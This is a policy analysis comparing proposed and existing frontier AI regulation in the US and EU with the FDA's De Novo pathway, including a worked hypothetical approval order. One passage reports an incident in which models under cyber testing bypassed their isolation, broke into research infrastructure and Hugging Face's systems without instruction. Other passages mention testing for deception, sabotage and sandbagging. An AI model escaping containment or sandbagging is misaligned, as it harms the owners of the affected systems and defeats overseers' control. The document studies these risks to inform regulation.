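The Trump administration began by asking for cooperation in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026. The order directed several agencies to create a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which get early access. The order sets no waiting period before public release, although some news reports describe the 30 days that way.

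The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. Its tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House presented it to AI companies at a closed meeting the next day. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it. Open models were less capable than the leading closed ones, which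 is a reason to test them less urgently. But their developers cannot withdraw them if a danger appears later, so testing before release matters more for them than for a model a company can switch off.

By August the government had already stopped relying only on voluntary cooperation. In mid-June a Commerce Department export-control directive forced Anthropic to take two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. 高 does not explain how or when either restriction ended.

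Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to assess models and to question the basis for the action against Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the programme is voluntary in name, but that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a risk to national security. Three senior officials shared responsibility for the work, with none clearly in charge.

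Practice has since moved closer to licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as the administration's current approach. It also reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

A developer under this system can face the delay of a licence without the usual protections. When the FDA declines a De Novo request, it must give the maker written reasons, and the maker knows which legal standard it failed to meet. In June the government had published no standard that Anthropic or OpenAI could have tested a model against.

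### The bills in Congress

The senators asked the White House to work with Congress on public rules. By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only licensing bill of the three because it alone would require approval before every release.

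Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. Maloy wants companies to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. However, the power to stop a model is for emergencies, when the model poses "a serious and immediate danger".

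The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version sorts developers into tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors.

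| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the regulator |
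| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier. One that spent $8 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or pay for an audit. The regulator may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so over time dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

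The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a safety standard that resembles the FDA's. A model's safeguards are adequate if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, an attack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

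Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. It would fail only if the chance of that damage rose above 4%. Aviation regulators instead limit how often a catastrophic failure may happen, and they do not relax the limit for more useful aircraft. The FDA weighs benefits against risks, but for one intended use, which makes both far easier to estimate.

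### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's licences are for the organisations that assess developers, not for the developers themselves. An applicant submits a plan of the benchmarks and methods it would use and explains how it would keep them up to date. The regulator may grant a licence only if the applicant is independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan is adequate. In a De Novo request, the maker similarly proposes the controls for its own device. The FRONTIER Act improves on this by having a testing organisation make the proposal, because that organisation does not profit directly from selling the model.

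Each verifier would have its own approved methods, so a developer could look for the verifier most likely to give a favourable report. The bill discourages this by requiring the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses, but the penalty applies only if somebody discovers the failure.

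If a verifier finds that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. The developer can then challenge the order in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

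The burden of proof therefore falls on the government, the reverse of De Novo. The sponsors' summary describes no power for the Secretary to stop a release merely because a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate. But the emergency power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions cover a model that carries such a chance today, even if no disaster is close. Courts would have to decide whether Congress meant that.

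The July version also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent another export-control action like the one against Anthropic, at least when the government's reason is such a risk.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary, objects that the July bill dropped an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so employees could report a danger to the regulator but might lose their jobs for it. It also criticises the bill for overriding state laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

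### Other powers to block a model

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. In September they were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They were also considering letting the government block unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. The senators had not published any text or settled who would test the models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

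A House bill on an AI "kill switch" would let regulators reduce a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down completely, depending on the threat, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. Companies would have to report certain incidents and keep records that investigators could use to find the cause. These powers would help most with models that run on the developer's own computers.

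Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. It would let the government act only against imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The July FRONTIER Act also contains a similar limit to imminent risks, so that limit cannot be the whole difference. Anthropic had earlier supported compulsory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, as 高 reported in August. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

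### Disclosure in California and duties in the EU

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025 and relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, while public bodies check the companies' claims. One purpose is to collect evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have enacted laws with similar duties, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*.

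California's SB 53 gives no official the power to refuse a release. A company can comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it. The FDA's regulation for retinal software also sets no minimum score, but the agency can still refuse clearance.

The EU regulates general-purpose models separately from the high-risk systems whose rules it has postponed. Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

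A developer in the EU does not need approval before releasing a model. The Commission can do its own evaluation of a model, and under Article 93 it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with fines for refusing. It can use this power to block a model even when there is no emergency.

The table compares these rules with a De Novo request. The White House row covers only the text of the June order because the framework that followed is secret.

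| Rule | What triggers it | Who tests | Who decides on release | Standard | What a refusal means | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Novo request | A device with no predicate | The maker | FDA | Probable benefits outweigh probable risks for the intended use | The maker may not sell | Orders and evidence for successful requests |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Computing used, plus the company's revenue and spending | The developer, auditors and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | The developer, unless the Secretary of Commerce steps in | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A renewable suspension of up to 90 days | Frameworks, model reports and redacted audits |
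| June 2026 executive order | A classified threshold for cyber capability | The government, if the developer agrees | The developer | None for release | The order provides for no refusal | No test results |
| California's SB 53 | Computing used, with more duties for companies with high revenue | The developer | The developer | The developer's own framework | The state cannot refuse, but can seek penalties for violations | Frameworks and model reports |
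| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Computing used, or designation by the Commission | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The developer, unless the Commission steps in | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A summary of the training data |

None of the four AI rules states what result a model must achieve on any published test.

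### The case against licensing

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, drafted an alternative to licensing in 2025. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* combines disclosure with the common law, under which courts develop rules by deciding individual disputes, including lawsuits over harm. A three-year "national learning period" would prevent what Ball calls "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations". The idea has some merit, because a regulator that writes detailed requirements before it understands the risks may lock in the wrong ones. The prospect of paying damages can also give developers a reason to prevent harm. But lawsuits are a poor safeguard against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay damages beyond what it owns and compensation cannot reverse deaths.

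In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute response to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state rules. Londono argues that a regulatory patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. This argument concerns which government should write the rules, so a single federal licence would satisfy it as well as a single federal disclosure law would.

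Delay is a more serious problem for licensing. Recent De Novo requests have taken about nine months on average. A frontier model held back that long could be well behind the frontier when released, and its users would have gone without its benefits. Writing the rules also takes time. Even the FRONTIER Act, which does not require approval, would give the regulator 180 days to write its main regulations and companies at least a year to publish their first frameworks. Mark and Scher favour approval regulation but think slow agency rulemaking is its largest legal obstacle.

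Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early restrictions on models themselves. According to 高, they argue that open-weight models increase competition and improve cyber defence, and that without them a few closed companies would form a monopoly. The concern is reasonable, although all three have a commercial interest in the outcome. A large company can spread the cost of a licence over more customers than a new rival can, and is likely to have more influence over the tests. The FRONTIER Act's tiers would protect small companies from most of the cost but do little about influence, because the regulator would still be writing rules for a few powerful firms that employ much of the available expertise.

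Critics also worry that officials could use a licence to favour or punish companies. The events of June 2026 make this easy to imagine, but they happened without a licensing law. A statute could reduce the danger by requiring officials to give reasons and letting courts review their decisions. Under FRONTIER, emergency orders must state their basis and the conditions for lifting them, and the Secretary must send each one to Congress.

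The constitutional objection to licensing is based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it happens. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about encryption software, a federal district court treated software as speech and sided with an academic who objected to a licence requirement. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to produce, but not its weights. They expect courts to allow approval regulation anyway, if developers have fair procedures for challenging decisions. Requiring researchers to keep their work secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat before stopping scientists from publishing.

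An agency would also need clear authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are reluctant to find sweeping new powers in old or vague laws. A licensing scheme built only on an executive order would therefore be vulnerable in court, which gives the government a reason to prefer a statute such as the MONITOR Act. Mark and Scher see less difficulty with due process, but advise lawmakers to specify what right a developer has to build a model and when that right begins. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both AI safety organisations. No court has yet ruled on a licence for a frontier model.

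### A supervised industry body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a compromise in July 2026 in which a new standards body would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release. Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokerage firms and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House was reviewing a similar plan that month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

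Such a body could pay salaries that attract people who understand frontier models and change its tests faster than a government agency can change a regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI officials from two federal agencies, warns that companies would be paying for their own evaluation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose products they rated, which damaged public trust. FINRA limits this danger by having more public members than industry members on its board, though public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

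The article recommends that people with no industry funding define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies pay for shared testing tools. This would keep the companies' money from influencing the most important decision, the pass mark. The body would need a legal right to examine models, since companies now grant access one release at a time under confidentiality agreements. It would also need strong security, because early access to every frontier model would make it a prime target for spies.

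Under Hassabis's plan, participation would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process was shown to work. If the body could then fail a model, it would be running a licensing system, and developers would need written reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal, as they would expect from a government agency.

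## A De Novo-style order for a frontier model, worked through

No regulator has written a De Novo-style order for a frontier model, but companies and the EU have produced much of what it would contain. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks. In its framework, each developer explains what dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them.

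The EU's version applies to several companies at once. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

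### An illustrative order

The order below is hypothetical. It assumes a regulator that can keep a model off the market, and it covers four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, harmful action by the model itself, and theft of the model's weights. A real order would probably need a row for mass manipulation too, which the EU code also lists. The order might identify the type like this:

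> A hosted frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that runs only on computers its developer controls and has reached the reference level for at least one risk in this order. The type includes versions that only the developer's staff can use. It excludes models whose weights the public can download.

Downloadable models would need a separate order requiring more proof before release, because their developers cannot withdraw them afterward. A reference level is the degree of ability at which a risk becomes serious enough to need controls. Under the EU code, each company defines its own measurable levels, but in this order the regulator would set them for all companies.

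In the table, "measurable now" means two competent inspectors using existing methods should reach the same answer. "Partly measurable" means a useful test exists, but experts do not agree on what result is good enough or how far to trust the test.

| Risk | Control | Evidence before release | Result needed for release | Duty after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Screen requests and answers; keep fuller access for vetted users. *Partly measurable* | Test whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws with its safeguards off. *Partly measurable* | Skilled testers cannot get that help with the safeguards on. *No agreed test* | Report serious breaches within five days. *Measurable now* |
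| Help with biological weapons | Screen requests and answers; exempt only vetted scientists. *Partly measurable* | Compare what people with basic training achieve with and without the model. *Partly measurable* | The model does not make an attack significantly more likely. *No agreed test* | Pay outsiders to find ways past the screening, and fix them by a set deadline. *Measurable now* |
| Harmful action by the model itself | Isolate the model in training; monitor its use of tools; be able to stop it within 35 seconds. *Measurable now* | Test for deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance. *Partly measurable* | A strong case that the model will not cause serious harm on its own. *No agreed test* | Investigate and report incidents and near misses. *Partly measurable* |
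| Theft of the weights | Encrypt the weights; record every copy; require several people to approve access. *Measurable now* | Hire an outside team to try to steal them. *Partly measurable* | A team with the skills, time and money named in the order fails. *Partly measurable* | Recheck who has access every six months. *Measurable now* |

The three cells with no agreed test are all in the column for the result needed. A regulator could therefore be precise about what a developer must do, but much less precise about the results the developer must achieve. The FDA's rules for retinal software don't set pass marks either, but a reviewer can at least count the cases the software misses.

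### Where the controls come from

The reference level for cyberattacks could come from OpenAI, which announced in September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model at that level as one that, given suitable tools, can find unknown security holes and work out how to use them against many strong defences, without a human directing each stage. This definition depends only on what the model itself can do, not on how it compares with other models. A regulator would still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how strong their defences must be.

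Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, though the company has other policies on misuse. A common order would close such gaps. Screening is harder for cyberattacks than for biology because a security engineer testing a company's own network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. A developer can measure how many known attack requests its filter blocks, but not how many harmless-looking requests contribute to an attack.

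A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for biology if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers (separate AI programs that check requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. An uplift study, which gives one group of volunteers the model and another group ordinary tools, can supply part of that argument. Researchers can test whether the volunteers complete a harmless laboratory exercise, but they cannot ask them to build the weapon.

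The controls on the model's own actions respond to a recent failure. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of some models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI has since begun monitoring every internal use that involves tools, because the incident showed that isolation alone could not contain such models (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)).

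OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. An inspector could check the second claim by timing a stop, but a quick stop helps only after a person or a monitoring program has noticed a problem.

It is much harder to show that a model has no tendency to cause harm. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on its tests. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. Under the policy at the time, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risk of the model pursuing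 its own goals.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse.

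Theft of the weights is the closest of the four to ordinary engineering. The EU code calls for a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, strong encryption, and a check at least every six months of who and what has access. It also describes one kind of attacker, a team of about ten experienced professionals who start with no access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Under the order, an outside team could attempt the theft with the same resources. If that team failed, it would be weak evidence that the developer could stop a foreign intelligence service, so the regulator would have to name the attackers it had in mind.

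Some rules on evidence would apply to every row. The EU code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, and it normally requires outside evaluators as well as the developer's own. Evaluators must have suitable access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The developer must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the scores.

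An order should also fix how many attempts the model gets. Developers have reported using methods such as counting a success if any of five attempts works, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Unless the order fixes the number, one company could honestly report 20% and another 67% for the same ability.

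### What a licensing regime could borrow

The most valuable thing to borrow from De Novo is the default that a new product stays off the market until its maker shows that controls are sufficient. In frontier AI the developer normally decides, and a company's promises can change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the promise to pause in the first version of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, reasoning that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

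A legal default would remove that dilemma among the companies it covered, because they would all have to wait. It would also delay useful models, so the order needs a quick exemption based on a short set of tests. A model that fell below the reference level on every test would need no further review, while a model above the level on any test would face the full order.

Early meetings would also address the problem that a developer can choose its tests after seeing how its model performs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says the company's framework specifies almost nothing about the tests. In a pre-submission, the developer and the regulator could agree on tests and pass marks before the developer had any results to protect. But the tests could go out of date during training. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its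 most accurate ones changed so often. The regulator could allow substitutions if it published the reason for each, but it would need staff who could judge whether the new test was an improvement.

De Novo also avoids a problem Anthropic had when it tried to write safeguards for models that did not yet exist. Its early policies listed the controls that each future level of ability would require, and the company later found such lists "overly rigid". An FDA reviewer writes special controls with a real product and its test results at hand. The Hugging Face incident shows how much this can matter, because a rule written in June 2026 might have required only isolation. The drawback of waiting for evidence is that the first model of a new kind arrives before the rules for it, and some of the evidence may come from an accident.

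Public decision summaries would let outsiders see what a regulator had accepted and why. Companies now write the public accounts of their own models. Under the EU code, the AI Office sees nearly the whole report on a model, but the developer must publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions and discloses that each redaction exists, a practice a regulator could copy. If testers defeated a biological filter, a full account of their method would help others repeat it, so the summary could report how many hours the testers needed and keep the method secret. Summaries should also cover decisions to refuse approval, which the FDA keeps confidential.

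If the first order bound every later developer, a company could not gain an advantage by leaving out an expensive control. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A small company might find that harder to afford than OpenAI does. An order could allow cheaper methods, as the EU code does by letting a developer replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective.

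The last element is the change control plan. A model can become more dangerous after release without new training, for instance if its developer gives it more tools or more computing power for each answer. The EU code counts both as possible reasons to reassess the model. If a deliberate change of this kind undermines the earlier case for safety, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

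A plan could spare developers much of that work for narrow changes, such as fixing a bug or improving a model's Portuguese. It could not sensibly cover retraining a model to be better at everything, because nobody can predict which dangerous abilities would also improve. Regulators who authorised such an open-ended plan would in effect be approving models that nobody had tested.

### Relying on the previous model

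A change plan covers versions of one model, but most of a regulator's work would come from successor models. Repeating every test for each one would be wasteful if little had changed, so both Anthropic's policy and the EU code let developers rely partly on an older model's tests when assessing a new one.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it promises a separate analysis of a newly released model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy does not quantify "significantly". An earlier version called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months of other improvements.

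The group of models used for comparison grows with each report, so the standard can move. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 agreed hacking tasks, and a rise of five or fewer counts as minor. If each successor solves four more than the last, the sixth will solve 44, though no single step will have counted as significant. This is predicate drift, except that the ability to do harm rises instead of the failure rate. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, and its regular reports limit the drift because each one must assess the absolute level of risk, which a 510(k) review never does. A regulator that copied the "significantly more capable" test without the regular reports would lose most of that protection.

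The EU code comes closer to substantial equivalence. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" if three things are true:

- it does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
- the new model scores no higher on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
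- it knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office updated reports every six months. These exemptions save real work and are sometimes sensible. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, gives the example of a company that trains a large model and two smaller ones together. Once the company has shown that the most capable model is safe, it has less to prove about the weaker ones if they have similar safeguards.

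The weak point is how a model becomes a reference. A model qualifies if it has completed the full assessment. It also qualifies if it was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. Congress made a similar choice for medical devices in 1976. The consequences are smaller here because few new frontier models will score as low as one from early 2025. But a developer could still use an old model that no outsider had evaluated as the reference to exempt a modest new one from outside evaluation.

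The code is less clear about whether a model that qualified by comparison can serve as a reference for another. Such a model has skipped parts of the full assessment, which suggests that it cannot, but the code does not say so expressly. One added sentence would settle this. If a reference model loses its status, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. This rule addresses the weakness that left surgical meshes on sale after their predicate was withdrawn.

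### Relying on a rival

A developer may also point to what other companies have released. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025).

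The clause is part of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI used the framework to classify Astra in September, but it was rewriting the framework by August, so the clause may not remain.

Anthropic's policy has no matching clause, but it allows the company to argue that its models add little "marginal risk" because other companies' models already exist. If Anthropic relies on this argument while risk across the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain the benefits of going ahead. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

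Some of Anthropic's commitments would make it more careful if its competitors were careful. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own models until it can. This commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that case.

The marginal argument has some merit. If anyone can already get instructions from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions may change little, and a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But the harm can still add up. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past each model's safeguards. The chance of success rises from 10% with one model to 34% with four, though the fourth developer could truthfully say that its model added only about seven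 percentage points.

The argument also depends on the assumption that someone found the rival's release acceptable. The rival may have released its model carelessly or broken its own rules, and a regulator may never have examined it. Metal-on-metal hip implants, for example, did not become safer when similar implants were already on sale.

The EU code makes a narrower comparison for theft. A developer need not follow the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. But it also means that one company's decision to publish its weights can lower the security required for every less capable model, even if no one has shown that publishing the weights was safe. A developer would also need to compare the relevant abilities, since a model that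 is worse overall could still be better at biology.

### A fixed reference level

If the reference level in the hacking example were fixed, the regulator would compare every successor with the original score of 20. The first successor, which scores 24, would pass as a minor change, but the second, which scores 28, would need a full review.

Companies have already used levels of this kind. Before adopting its current policy, Anthropic promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The rule did not depend on Opus 4.5 being safe, because Anthropic used it only to decide which later models needed more scrutiny.

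A model meets Anthropic's current threshold for novel biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would require one of a few hundred leading specialists in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline date can determine the result of an uplift study. Suppose 10% of teams complete an exercise with 2023 tools, 20% with last year's model and 25% with the new one. The new model adds five percentage points over last year's model, which might look tolerable, but 15 over the 2023 tools.

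A fixed level needs maintenance because test questions leak into training data and software companies repair the flaws that a hacking test depends on. The regulator could keep a copy of the original reference model and run it on each new set of tasks, so that scores from different years stay comparable. It may also need to change the level itself as evidence about real harm comes in. If the level is public, officials would have to announce and defend the change.

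According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now wants developers to agree on a shared series of capability thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check, which are the parts a regulator would find hardest to write.

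If a new model exceeded a reference level, the controls in the order would apply and the developer would have to show that they worked on that model, but the model would not have to be banned. The developer could reuse evidence that the changes from the previous model do not affect, such as an inspection of the same data centre. It should not reuse the previous model's filter test results, because a filter tuned to one model's answers may miss the same dangerous information when a more capable model words it differently.

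## General-purpose use, harm to third parties and use before release

De Novo review assumes that a product has a stated purpose, that the people it may harm are mostly the people it is supposed to help, and that they come into contact with it only when it goes on sale or into a trial. It also assumes that the maker can withdraw the product if something goes wrong and that the regulator can publish its requirements. Each of these assumptions fails for some frontier models.

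*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines several of these obstacles, mostly by comparing AI with drugs. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of the FDA's control of medicines. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if lawmakers copied it unchanged, but they do not think the obstacles are permanent.

### A product without a stated purpose

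A device's intended use limits what the FDA has to consider. Developers offer frontier models for almost anything a customer might want to do with a computer, so no set of tests could cover every use.

One approach is to regulate each use of a general-purpose model separately. The FDA already does this when it reviews a finished medical device rather than the language model it uses. The FDA would review an insulin app built on a model, and whoever regulates hiring would review hiring software built on the same model. Each product would then have a stated purpose. This should work for mistakes in ordinary products, but it does little about misuse, because a criminal who wants help breaking into a bank's network will not submit that use for approval.

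To address misuse, the regulator has to look at what the model can do. Governments already control dangerous microbes on this basis. US laboratories generally have to register before holding certain pathogens, whatever they plan to do with them. An AI regulator using this approach would still have to decide what counts as one model.

Carpenter and Ezell write that the regulated unit for medicines is the molecule, which is the same in every pill. An AI model is much easier to alter. A customer can retrain it on new examples (fine-tuning) or connect it to software that lets it take actions. Either change can make the model more dangerous, so the law has to specify which changes create a new model that needs its own approval.

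*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft of the argument, argues that dangerous models escape review if the definition is too narrow, and that the regulator's staff miss them if it is so broad that there are too many models to check. Suppose an agency has 40 reviewers and ten new models a year, so four people can spend the whole year on each model. If the law also counted 2,000 altered versions as new models, each reviewer would have about a week per version. Carpenter adds that the number could grow much faster if models began to produce other models.

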